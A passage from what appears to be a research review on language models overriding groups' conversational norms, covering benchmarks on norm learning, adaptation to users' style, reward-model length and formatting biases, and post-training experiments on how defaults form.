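For some other norms, the accompanying text gives higher rates (e.g. 0.790 instead of 0.545 for a tick symbol), so these rates are safer to use for comparing norms than as absolute levels.

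The study's design, rather than a preference for long answers, could explain the results for length norms. A newcomer may write three paragraphs without having learned any norm, because that is a natural way to set out an argument. Explaining an answer to a hard exam question in under 30 words is difficult for anyone. The theory-of-mind module was unlikely to find a length norm because it was prompted to ignore differences in length and verbosity. The results also include a norm of writing more than 200 words, with a compliance rate of 2 per cent, but the newcomer was instructed to keep its messages under 200 words and had to break the norm to comply.

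The norms closest to register concern stock phrases, such as greetings and farewells, rather than the formality of a whole message. Some of these phrases are typical of chat models, but the models did better with a plus-minus sign, which few people use in conversation, than with "Great question!" or a friendly greeting. The opposite would be expected if trained habits largely determined compliance. The comparison is uneven because a symbol can go anywhere while a greeting must come first, but it shows that familiarity wasn't enough to produce compliance.

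### Copying habits that are not norms

Members of a group also have personal habits that nobody else needs to share. If Mr Kowalski ends every message with a proverb, the committee's assistant should still write "Mrs Adeyemi" but has no reason to add proverbs. Wynn and colleagues tested this distinction by giving the knowledgeable members quirks that the group didn't enforce.

The modules often copied the quirks along with the norm. In one debate the only real requirement was a lightning-bolt symbol. The theory-of-mind module identified it, but wrongly added that every message must also contain a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Modules that followed the true norm more often generally copied more quirks too. Using refusals as evidence, as the contrastive and theory-of-mind modules do, reduced the copying but did not stop it.

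Wynn and colleagues then gave members quirks that used up many words, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and told it about the limit, so copying a quirk left less room for the rest of its reply. Accuracy and compliance fell sharply for nearly all the modules, and both fell by more than half when the module ran on Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the models they tried in that role. They conclude that the models imitate indiscriminately. For Direct Edit, the imitation is partly due to the instructions, which call for consistency with the transcripts and don't mention that only some habits matter. The conclusion is better supported for the contrastive module, whose instructions define a norm as something that leads to exclusion if a member doesn't follow it.

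A model that copies everything adapts too much, which is the opposite fault to overriding local norms. Neither SCENE nor LoSoNA would detect this, since each scores a reply against a single norm. An assistant that copied a group's proverbs as well as its titles would still get full marks for forms of address. A model can therefore score highly on these benchmarks by imitation, without recognising which habits the group cares about.

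A stronger model was more selective in a different setting. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates places such as a café or a clothes shop on a grid, where a newcomer has to run an errand without breaking a hidden rule, such as which door to use or what shape the queue takes. A red cross appears on anyone who breaks the rule. For eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly, the researchers gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still followed six of the eight perfectly and never mistook the habit for the real rule, though in one case it interpreted the pauses as a sign of queueing and right of way.

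The test was favourable to the model because it had already mastered those eight rules. More generally, the models tended to infer rules that didn't exist. An LLM judge classified 43 per cent of the rules that Claude Opus 5 listed at the end of its visits as neither stated nor implied by the real rule, even though that model had the highest success rate of all.

### Failures without a social habit

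Li and colleagues also measured how much of the difficulty lies in finding out the rule. After 200 steps of experience, GPT-5.6 Sol completed its errands without breaking the rule in 44.0 per cent of test episodes. When it was told the rule, it succeeded in 90.7 per cent. The shortest route broke the rule in every test under both conditions, but the model nearly always avoided that route when it knew the rule. Most of the failures must therefore have come from not having learned the rule properly, and a habit of friendliness or informality could not have caused them.

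The models' beliefs about the rule improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after they had seen someone else break it, and hardly at all after they had watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief while other characters made 173 moves that contradicted it without any penalty, and changed its mind only when it was penalized itself. LoSoNA's demonstrations almost all show other people complying, which helped the models least. If models learn as poorly from chat messages as from movements on a grid, some of their failures in LoSoNA would have happened whatever their default style was.

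In one of the norms Wynn and colleagues tested, every message had to begin with the invented word "gramblix", and in another it had to begin with "zorbax". Using Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B complied 62 per cent of the time with the first norm and 1.6 per cent with the second. Both norms require the same departure from ordinary writing, so a habit of ordinary openings can't explain the difference. Wynn and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how the model splits words into pieces, or which examples it happened to see.

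Ordinary English is, in a sense, a default. A model that keeps writing "and" among people who write "drendal" breaks their norm in the direction of that default, so it meets the three conditions for an override. But the default may not have caused the failure, since a model that hasn't learned the new word can only use the old one. The same could be true of an assistant that writes "Margaret". To find out, researchers could add an arbitrary norm to the committee's chat, for example by having every member end messages with "(end)" as often as they use a title. If the assistant missed both conventions equally often, poor learning would be enough to explain the failures. If it picked up "(end)" but kept writing "Margaret", a habit of informality would be the better explanation.

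## Implicit cues compared with explicit instructions

In a group chat, a model can see how the members treat one another, but in a one-to-one conversation its main clue to the right style is the user's own wording. Someone who writes only "Next." probably wants a different kind of answer from someone who writes three apologetic sentences. The wording shows how the user talks, but it is not strictly evidence of a local norm, because nobody demonstrates a suitable reply. The model has to work out how to answer from general social knowledge.

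### One question from eight kinds of user

C-ISA, a Chinese-language benchmark, tests whether models do this. In *Know Your Place*, Tian, Xing and colleagues (2026) started with 500 neutral questions about computing, work, everyday emergencies and general knowledge. They had a language model rewrite each question in eight voices, making 4,000 messages, with one voice for each combination of high or low social power, high or low emotional arousal, and expert or novice knowledge. They kept a message only if GPT-5.2 could recover all three properties from the wording, and human checkers removed any that seemed implausible or ambiguous.

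Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, answered every message twice. In the implicit condition they received only the message. In the explicit condition, a system prompt also told them who the user was and what strategy suited that user. Gemini 3 Pro then scored the replies from 1 to 5 for social appropriateness, with a different rubric for each kind of user. The gap score is the difference between the two conditions:

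gap = score with the system prompt − score without it

Tian and colleagues call this the "Agnosia Delta", after "social agnosia", their name for a model's failure to respond to implicit social cues.

One of the eight users is an "angry boss", who has power and strong feelings but little technical knowledge. In the paper's illustration, this user asks about the biological clock: "What is this garbage? Cut the crap! Point only!" Without a system prompt, the reply begins with a textbook definition of the circadian rhythm. With the prompt "Be Submissive & Concise", it becomes "In short: The 'Sleep Timer' in your brain. Done." Over all 500 angry-boss messages, GPT-4o's average score rose from 1.64 to 3.48, and Kimi-K2's rose from 1.89 to 4.97. The average gain for the angry boss was 2.5 points, the largest for any of the eight users.

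### Noticing the user and knowing what to do

Tian and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary social competence but don't use it in natural conversation. The experiment can't establish this, because the system prompt both identifies the user and supplies the strategy. A model that hasn't learned how people treat an angry superior could still follow the instruction "Be Submissive & Concise". The gap therefore mixes failures to recognize the cue with failures to know how to respond to it.

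The scoring adds to the problem. For the angry boss, the judge rewards an unconditional apology, talk of refunds or compensation only, and as few words as possible. It penalises explaining causes or correcting the user. This is much the same strategy that the system prompt recommends, so a high score in the explicit condition mainly shows that the model followed its instructions. (The exact wording of the prompts is unclear. The appendix lists style instructions that supposedly served for both the rewriting and the system prompts, but they describe how the user should sound.)

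A third possibility is that the model detected the anger and had learned that some people would grovel in response, but still gave a calm explanation. Tian and colleagues count this as a failure, but did not ask users which reply they preferred. The rubric also suits a complaint about a faulty purchase, where a refund is possible, better than a question about the biological clock.

The gap score can also be small for both good and bad behaviour. With the "interviewer", who presses for underlying principles, GPT-4o scored badly both without the prompt (1.98) and with it (2.09), while Kimi-K2 scored well in both conditions (4.75 and 5.00). Without the prompt, Kimi-K2 averaged above 4 for six of the eight users, which seems to conflict with the claim that all the models' unprompted scores cluster at 1 and 2.

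Averaged over the six models, the gaps are about 1.25 points for the four powerful users and 1.6 for the other four, so they don't simply grow with the user's power, as Tian and colleagues suggest they do. The second-largest gap, 2.3 points, is for the "desperate expert", who has little power and wants sympathy in technical jargon.

Two more system prompts would help separate the explanations. One would state only that the user is an angry superior, and the other only that the reply should be deferential and short. If the first worked as well as the full prompt, the model must already have had the strategy and either failed to detect the user's status or failed to act on it. If only the second worked, the model probably lacked the strategy. A vaguer prompt, like LoSoNA's hint that a norm may be present, could test whether drawing the model's attention to the user's manner is enough.

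### Reply length without a prompt

Reply length doesn't depend on a judge's rubric, but the averages are less informative than they look. DeepSeek-V3.2's replies fell from 577 to 335 tokens (the word fragments that models process) when it received the system prompt. GPT-4o's barely changed, from 246 to 239, and neither did Kimi-K2's, from 522 to 514. The stable averages conceal large changes in opposite directions:

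| Model | All eight users | Arrogant boss | Angry boss | Humble student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 246 → 239 | 116 → 14 | 191 → 66 | 262 → 356 |
| Kimi-K2 | 522 → 514 | 84 → 30 | 353 → 55 | 553 → 834 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 577 → 335 | 193 → 42 | 353 → 38 | 579 → 491 |

The first figure in each pair is the length without the prompt. Even then, the models adjusted length in the expected direction, though much less than when instructed. GPT-4o's unprompted averages run from 116 tokens for the arrogant boss to 367 for the interviewer, and Kimi-K2's from 84 for the arrogant boss to 814 for the desperate expert. In all six models, the arrogant boss received the shortest replies and the angry boss the second shortest. These results don't support Tian and colleagues' statement that unprompted replies converge on a similar, moderate length whoever the user is.

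Even this adjustment may not involve much social inference. The style guide for the arrogant boss suggests phrases such as "Be brief" and "No explanations", and the angry boss in the illustration demands "Point only!" A model that replies briefly to such a message is following a stated instruction. The rewriting also changed what some users wanted to know. In the interviewer's version, a complaint that goods bought on a livestream didn't match their description became a request to explain the mechanism behind such mismatches, which takes longer to answer.

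A few other results need caution. Tian and colleagues describe the unprompted replies to the angry boss as defensive, meaning long and full of negations, but three of the six models used negations at a higher rate with the prompt. Separate tables of significance tests give longer lengths for the same conditions (335 instead of 191 for GPT-4o and the angry boss) without explaining the unit. In a follow-up with two models from outside China, Llama 3.1-70B had average scores as low as 0.14 on a scale that starts at 1, so something must have gone wrong with the scoring.

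Reply length also varied with the user's manner in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026), in which language models played cooks with different manners in 18,000 conversations with three small assistants. Cooks who kept to bare commands such as "next" got the shortest replies, 30 to 43 words per recipe step, while engaged cooks who asked varied questions got 58 to 77. Some of the difference may come from the engaged cooks asking more questions at each step. Insults did not shorten the replies. Rude cooks got 44 to 66 words, more than polite and engaged ones with the same assistant, although the paper reverses this in one summary line. The assistants seem to have responded more to terseness than to hostility. C-ISA's angry boss is both terse and hostile, so that case can't separate the two effects.

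### Copying the user's words

Other researchers have found that models adapt to their partners' language, sometimes more than people do. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, took conversations from a collection of everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. They gave sixteen Llama and Gemma models at least five turns of each conversation and asked for the next one. They compared the models' turns with what the human speaker had actually said and with a turn picked at random from the same collection.

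One of their measures compares the lengths of two successive turns, a and b:

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

If a user writes 10 words and the model answers in 12, the similarity is 1 − 2/22, or 0.91. A 40-word answer would score 1 − 30/50, or 0.40. Blevins and colleagues used the same formula for function words, such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions, and also counted how many of the model's words were new.

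The models usually matched the previous turn better than a random turn did. They matched it better than the human speaker had in 62.5 per cent of comparisons for length and 79.2 per cent for reuse of words. Instruction-tuned models generally converged less than base models. Blevins and colleagues think models converge because training on complete documents, often by a single author, teaches them to keep a text consistent. If so, the convergence has a different cause from accommodation in people, who adjust to one another for social reasons.

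The length result is weak evidence about verbosity, because Blevins and colleagues cut every reply off at 40 tokens. A model that would have written three paragraphs counted as having written about two sentences. A model can also match the previous speaker's function words without adjusting to them. The largest Llama base model used few quantifiers, words such as "some" and "many", whether or not the previous speaker had used one. Since most turns in the everyday dialogues contain none, the model often matched them by default.

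Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, turned to real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so the results may not hold for current ones. For each kind of word, the measure is the probability that a reply contains it when the previous message did, minus the probability that a reply contains it at all:

convergence = P(word in reply | word in message) − P(word in reply)

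If ChatGPT uses a negative word in 40 per cent of all its replies, but in 61 per cent of its replies to messages that contain one, its convergence is 0.21. Blevins found about that level for negation in English, compared with 0.08 for users. Averaged over all function words, convergence was 0.068 for ChatGPT and 0.035 for its users, and for nouns it was 0.442 and 0.141. The users' scores were close to those of people talking to other people, and ChatGPT converged more than its users did in all eight languages.

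The noun score reflects the subject of the conversation as well as style. Blevins tried to limit this by choosing nouns with synonyms where possible, but an answer to a question about a contract normally includes the word "contract". Long replies also have more room to repeat it. Answering questions can't be the whole explanation, because volunteers who gave technical support in a human chat room converged no more than the people they were helping.

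### Naming a group without describing its style

Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, found much less adaptation. They collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities associated with lower or higher socioeconomic status. They gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each text to complete, then compared the completions with the originals on 94 features of style.

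The first of three prompts asked only for a completion, the second also asked for the same style, tone and diction, and the third added that the writer had a lower or upper socioeconomic status. The third prompt named the writer's group but, unlike C-ISA's explicit condition, did not describe how its members write.

The first two prompts gave similar results. The models reproduced some real differences, such as the higher rate of pronouns and verbs in the lower-status texts, but missed many others. Naming the status made the completions for the two groups differ more, though often in the wrong way. All four models exaggerated the difference in word length, using shorter words than real lower-status writers and longer words than real upper-status writers. Mistral and Qwen wrote longer texts for the upper-status group, although that group's real posts were shorter. Bassignana and colleagues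 describe such results as caricature.

This makes it harder to accept the competence reading of C-ISA. When the prompt named a group but gave no strategy, the models changed their style but did not reliably get it right. The comparison is loose because continuing someone's text is a different task from answering them. The models may also have had little to detect, since 25 words are a small sample of style and the two groups' Reddit posts differed in reading difficulty by only 0.14 of a school grade on one standard measure. One model's completions changed only slightly when Bassignana and colleagues gave it up to 80 words. They also inferred writers' status from topics such as poverty or sailing, so some writers may be in the wrong group.

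### Preferences applied in the wrong place

Models can also follow a user's known wishes too readily. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave models a memory containing facts and preferences about an invented user, then asked them to write on the user's behalf to someone such as a tax official or a landlord. The preferences covered role, format, tone, nicknames, and markers such as emoji or bold type. Three of the researchers served as annotators and had agreed which preferences suited each message. For instance, bold type might be acceptable in a letter to a tax official, but jokes would not.

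Yoon and colleagues report how often a model applies preferences that it should suppress and how often it applies those that fit. A model that always applied them would score 100 per cent on both, much as a model with one fixed style follows one of two opposing norms and breaks the other. They also tried a prompt that told the models to include only appropriate preferences, without saying which ones those were:

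| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied with the added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro hardly distinguished between suitable and unsuitable preferences until it was prompted to, and then did so well. The use of suitable preferences fell by less than four points in every model. This is better evidence than C-ISA provides that models have an ability they weren't using, because the prompt didn't specify which preferences to leave out. However, the original prompt's wording, that the memories "should be considered" in constructing the response, may have caused some of the failures.

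Nicknames and markers were among the hardest preferences to suppress. In one example, a message to a property insurance agent, written for a user who liked the nickname "Rambo", opened with "It's Rambo here!" If Mrs Adeyemi had asked her own assistant to call her Maggie, a model with this fault might sign her letter to the council "Maggie". The informality would come from her stored preference rather than the model's default, so this would not be an override as defined here.

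Newer models have a similar problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and six other models on 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request are the same in both situations, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user has plenty of credit in the first situation but only enough for coffee from an urn in the second. Opus 5 picked the urn coffee in the second situation when choosing from four replies, but when writing its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

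Across the eight models, 71 to 92 per cent of the written pairs used the preference in both situations. The range was almost the same for pairs in which the model had chosen correctly from the four replies. So a model can recognise a suitable answer and still not write one, though the list of options may have drawn attention to the choice. The figures for written answers depend on an LLM judge that counted even implicit use of a preference, and they exclude answers that offered both alternatives.

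### Matching words and following norms

A model can copy a user's words too closely and still miss what the situation calls for, because reusing a noun only requires repeating something in the last message. To answer an angry boss, the model has to infer the relationship and then write in a way that may be quite unlike the message, since matching an angry person's insults rarely calms them.

C-ISA measures both appropriateness and the similarity of the models' function words to the user's under the same conditions. When the system prompt included instructions on how to treat the arrogant boss, all six models scored higher on appropriateness, but their function words became less like the user's. GPT-4o's appropriateness rose from 2.59 to 4.86, while its similarity fell from 0.277 to 0.208. With the angry boss, both measures rose in all six models. The similarity scores for the arrogant boss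 are rough because 14-token replies contain few function words, but they don't support using similarity as a substitute for appropriateness.

The main measures capture different things:

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence in nouns or function words (Blevins) | Reuse of the user's kinds of words | Whether the reply suits the relationship |
| Similarity in length (Blevins and colleagues) | Whether turns are about equally long | Whether a short question needs a long answer |
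| Comparison with the original text (Bassignana and colleagues) | How closely a continuation fits a writer's style | How the model would answer that writer |
| Appropriateness score (Tian and colleagues) | Fit with the researchers' strategy for each user | Whether real users want that strategy |
| Unsuitable preferences applied (Yoon and colleagues) | Failure to hold back a known preference | Response to cues in the user's wording |

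None of these studies measures what a model calls its user. The housing committee's assistant could show both faults in a private chat with Mrs Adeyemi. Researchers could vary whether she writes "quotation" or "estimate" and whether she signs as "Mrs Adeyemi" or "Margaret", while her account always shows her full name. If the assistant always adopted her word for the document but called her Margaret however she signed, it would score well on convergence and still address her wrongly when she signed as "Mrs Adeyemi".

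## Training experiments on where defaults come from

Tests of finished models can reveal a habit but not which stage of training produced it. To find the source, researchers can examine the signal that steers post-training, compare a model before and after post-training, or train copies of one model in opposite directions. Recent studies have used each of these methods to study answer length, opinions or cultural values. They don't directly explain why an assistant writes "Margaret", but they show how such a habit could form and what else might change with it.

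### What reward models and judges prefer

In 2023 and 2024, several research groups found that reward models and LLM judges tended to favour longer answers. A chat model trained on such scores would learn to write more, which is how Borisov and colleagues explained the surplus text in YapBench. Current reward models fit this explanation less well.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem they had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in both versions. The table shows how often each model did so:

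| Reward model | Correct answer short | Correct answer padded | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, which dates from 2023, did no better than chance unless the correct answer was the longer one. The four newer models tended to favor shorter answers. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such corrections can go too far. But the padding may partly explain this result. A small Llama model, told to add explanation and context, wrote the long versions and may have introduced mistakes or tedious text that a good reward model should penalize.

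The results were different on general requests, which are closer to what a committee asks its assistant. Fein and colleagues took 64 answers to each of 512 requests and correlated reward with length among the answers to the same request. The correlation was 0.17 for DeBERTa, between 0.07 and 0.13 for the three Skywork models, and −0.06 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. So three of the four models that gave padded maths answers lower rewards tended to give longer answers slightly higher rewards here. These correlations are weak, and some of the longer answers may have been better. Fein and colleagues also didn't train chat models on these rewards, so their study doesn't show how much of the bias would reach a finished assistant.

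LLM judges matter for the same reason, because developers can use their verdicts as preference data. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one:

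| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

One sentence in the paper describes the bias as negative for all the models, but these figures contradict it. Over 50 pairs, Claude chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large for chance to be a likely explanation. In another test, Soumik cut complete answers to about 40 per cent of their length, and every judge preferred the complete version at least 88 per cent of the time. A judge can therefore reward useful length without rewarding padding. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may differ.

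### Preferences about tone

Some evidence suggests that training signals favour a particular manner as well as a particular length. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models preferred them to confidently worded wrong ones less often, by an average of 23 percentage points. People often use such hedges in conversation, so a model trained on these rewards could sound more certain than the people it talks to.

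Four of Soumik's five judges also usually preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. GPT-4o was the exception. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. A chat model that learned from such verdicts might use headings and bullet points even when answering a casual question.

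Fein and colleagues also found that all five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured how typical a text was of that model compared with nine others, and the correlations with reward ranged from 0.18 to 0.37. This preference could help a familiar assistant manner spread without anyone choosing it. But the measure doesn't show which features of the text raised the scores, and Qwen's typical answers may have been better.

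Neither study tests forms of address, and Soumik lists formal versus casual register among the dimensions left unmeasured. Researchers could test this directly with little effort by giving a reward model the housing committee's chat and two replies that differ only in whether they use "Margaret" or "Mrs Adeyemi", then repeating the comparison with a chat in which everyone uses first names. If "Margaret" scored higher after both chats, the reward would favour first names whichever form the group used.

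### How a small preference becomes a strong default

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain how reward training can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. The standard method looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here x is the context, y is a reply and r is the reward for that reply. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model, with KL measuring the distance between the two models' probabilities. A larger β weakens the penalty and so increases the pressure to earn reward. The best solution is

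π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a choice between two replies, this becomes a simple rule: the new odds are the old odds multiplied by e^(β × reward gap). Because the gap sits in an exponent, raising β makes even a tiny gap decisive.

Suppose that "Margaret" earns 0.1 more reward than "Mrs Adeyemi" in every chat. Suppose also that the base model uses the first name half the time when it sees no convention, and 5 per cent of the time after a dozen surnames. The formula then gives these rates for "Margaret":

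| Pressure (β) | No convention visible | Chat full of surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 62% | 8% |
| 20 | 88% | 28% |
| 50 | 99% | 89% |

With β at 20, if a base model started at 95 per cent on both measures, its use of first names in informal chats would rise to 99.3 per cent and its compliance in formal chats would fall to 72 per cent. So the mechanism can produce a gap much like SCENE's 0.993 and 0.643. But I chose the inputs for illustration, and the other possible sources could also produce such a gap.

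The example depends on the reward gap being the same in every chat. The reward r(x, y) is a function of the context as well as the reply, so a reward model could score "Mrs Adeyemi" higher once the members had used surnames. The same exponential would then strengthen adaptation. So whether reward training causes overrides depends on how well the reward model accounts for the chat, which the test with two names would measure.

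### Training copies of a model towards opposite sides

Dierking and colleagues also tested the effects of one-sided training. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions that GPT-4 generated and research students reviewed. Each decision has two reasonable options that express opposite sides of one of six cultural values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The researchers trained 12 copies of each model (Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini), one for each side of each value. To see whether a preference would spread to new subjects, they kept all questions about work and family out of the training.

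They measured three things on questions that the models had not seen in training:

- the default, which is how often a copy chooses the trained side when the prompt favours neither;
- steerability, which is how often it follows an instruction to take one side and, in a separate prompt, an instruction to take the other;
- recognition, which is how often it can pick the option that expresses a described side, again for both sides.

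These are the averages for Llama 3.1 after training on example answers, and after a later repair:

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

On work and family questions, the copies chose the trained side 99 per cent of the time and passed the steering test about 1 per cent of the time. The training had evidently made them favour that side even on subjects it did not cover.

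A strong default doesn't always make a model hard to steer. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The default became almost total at every level of pressure, but steerability stayed above 80 per cent under the weakest pressure and fell below 25 per cent under the strongest. Similarly, two assistants could both write "Margaret" in a new chat, but only one might switch after seeing the surnames.

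In runs with a learned reward model, Llama chose the trained side 52 per cent of the time with β at 5 and 90 per cent with β at 50. Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement among raters by reversing some preference labels. At the highest pressure, a three-to-one majority produced as strong a default as unanimous labels (93 and 92 per cent), and a 55 to 45 split still produced 70 per cent. If style works the same way, a first-name greeting that three in four raters preferred could become nearly universal. These percentages are rough because each setting had only one training run and the models placed, on average, less than half their probability on the two answer letters being compared.

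### Unable to recognise or unwilling to follow

Dierking and colleagues call it a "can't" failure when a model doesn't follow an instruction because it cannot identify the answer the instruction calls for, and a "won't" failure when it can identify that answer but gives a different one. In the multiple-choice tests, recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed, so they conclude that "can't" failures are more common. On a smaller set of questions, recognition succeeded but the model still didn't comply.

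Other results in the paper weaken this conclusion. The copies may have learned to choose the trained option whatever a two-choice question asked, in which case they would fail the recognition test even if they could still tell the sides apart. Their free-text answers support this possibility. An LLM judge rated those answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral and 7 was full agreement with the side named in the instruction. When the instruction named the untrained side, Llama's average fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 after, so its answers still tended to favor a side that it almost never chose in the multiple-choice version. Forms of address and answer length appear in free text, so this smaller loss is probably more relevant to them.

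The recognition test doesn't measure a precondition for steering, since Llama passed the steering test more often than the recognition test before any training. When Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with political survey questions, steerability fell from 46 to 31 per cent while recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent, so lost recognition doesn't explain the lost steerability here.

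To repair the final Llama copies, the researchers trained them only on recognition questions. Steerability returned to at least 77 per cent in all 12 copies, and most kept their trained default. One lost it, choosing the trained side only 35 per cent of the time. In free text, the repaired copies followed instructions slightly better than the original model, although some gave many malformed answers. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the repair may have taught the copies to attend to such prompts again without restoring any lost knowledge. Even so, the one-sided training had not permanently destroyed steerability, and a model can regain it while keeping its default.

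A comparable repair would be to train the committee's assistant on questions such as "How do the members of this chat address one another?" and then test whether it starts writing "Mrs Adeyemi". This might not work, because the assistant would still have to treat the members' habit as a guide to its own reply.

### Learning from examples after post-training

Dierking and colleagues told their models explicitly which side to take, whereas a group shows its norm by example. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models adapt to examples, comparing the base and released instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. In a typical task, the model sees one person's answers to several survey questions and has to predict the next answer. General knowledge helps little, because the model must learn what this particular person thinks. Other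 tasks use people's preferences between chatbots, their judgements about number patterns, or short texts from one source.

Sorensen and colleagues report 76 comparisons of accuracy between tuned and base models, across tasks and model families. The tuned model did significantly worse in 35, about the same in 33 and better in 7, which leaves one unaccounted for. They tried three prompt formats on each tuned model and used its best result, so an unsuitable prompt is unlikely to explain the losses. On eight ordinary tests of ability, also with examples in the prompt, tuning helped in 8 of 24 comparisons and hurt in 2. Tuning therefore hurt accuracy mostly on tasks where the examples had to change the model's expectations.

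The differences in accuracy could be small. These are the results for predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, with up to 21 examples:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Loss, base | Loss, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 1.50 | 4.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 1.74 | 4.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 1.76 |

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's real answer, so lower is better. Tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy by less than two points but more than doubled its loss, because the tuned model was far too confident in its first choice. The average gap between Gemma's confidence and its accuracy grew from 1.5 to 22 percentage points. On free-text tasks, the tuned models had a higher loss in 117 of 144 comparisons. Gemma's loss also doubled on a set of chatbot replies, so the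 increase wasn't only due to difficulty with the way people write.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give models strong expectations that examples can't easily override, or that models may practise too much on tasks with a single right answer. The first suggestion closely matches the idea of a default overriding a local norm. But their comparison covers everything developers did between the base model and the release, so it doesn't show which stage is responsible.

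### From values and opinions to style

How far these results apply to style is uncertain. A cultural value is an attitude that recurs across many decisions, while a form of address is a small choice that people make many times in one conversation. Dierking and colleagues applied a single one-sided signal, which they distinguish from the mixed aims of ordinary post-training. Their steering prompts also specified exactly what the model should do. Sorensen and colleagues' tasks are closer to a group chat because the model has only examples to go on, but predicting someone's opinion differs from joining a conversation in its members' style.

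Researchers could combine the two designs by training one copy of a base model towards first names and another towards titles, using the same messages for both, and saving versions of each throughout training. They would then test every version in the committee's chat and in an otherwise identical chat among friends on first-name terms. If each copy overrode the opposite convention equally often, a one-sided training signal would be enough to produce the failure in either direction. If the copy trained towards titles still adapted to the friends while the other kept writing "Margaret" to the committee, something else, such as the frequency of first names in pretraining text, must also contribute. Even a clear result would show only that post-training can cause the gap, not that it did in the six models SCENE tested.

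### Remedies

One remedy is to correct the reward model. Fein and colleagues recorded its internal activations for padded and short correct answers and subtracted one average from the other, which gives a direction p associated with length. They then removed that component from each activation h before the model calculated the reward:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

With this correction, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a padded correct answer to a wrong one 75.5 per cent of the time, up from 56.2 per cent. DeBERTa's preference for padded answers disappeared. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. After the direction was removed, a simple classifier could barely tell long answers from short ones in most of the models, though not in the smallest Skywork model. A single direction therefore seems to carry most of the information about length. The preference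 for particular models' styles was harder to isolate, which suggests that removing a preference for an assistant-like manner would take more than one such correction.

These directions belong to reward models and don't show where a chat model represents verbosity or formality. Researchers also use similar directions to steer chat models, but this can damage the text. In *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), adding a direction to the activations of a chat version of Pythia-2.8B steered the replies strongly only when their quality had collapsed.

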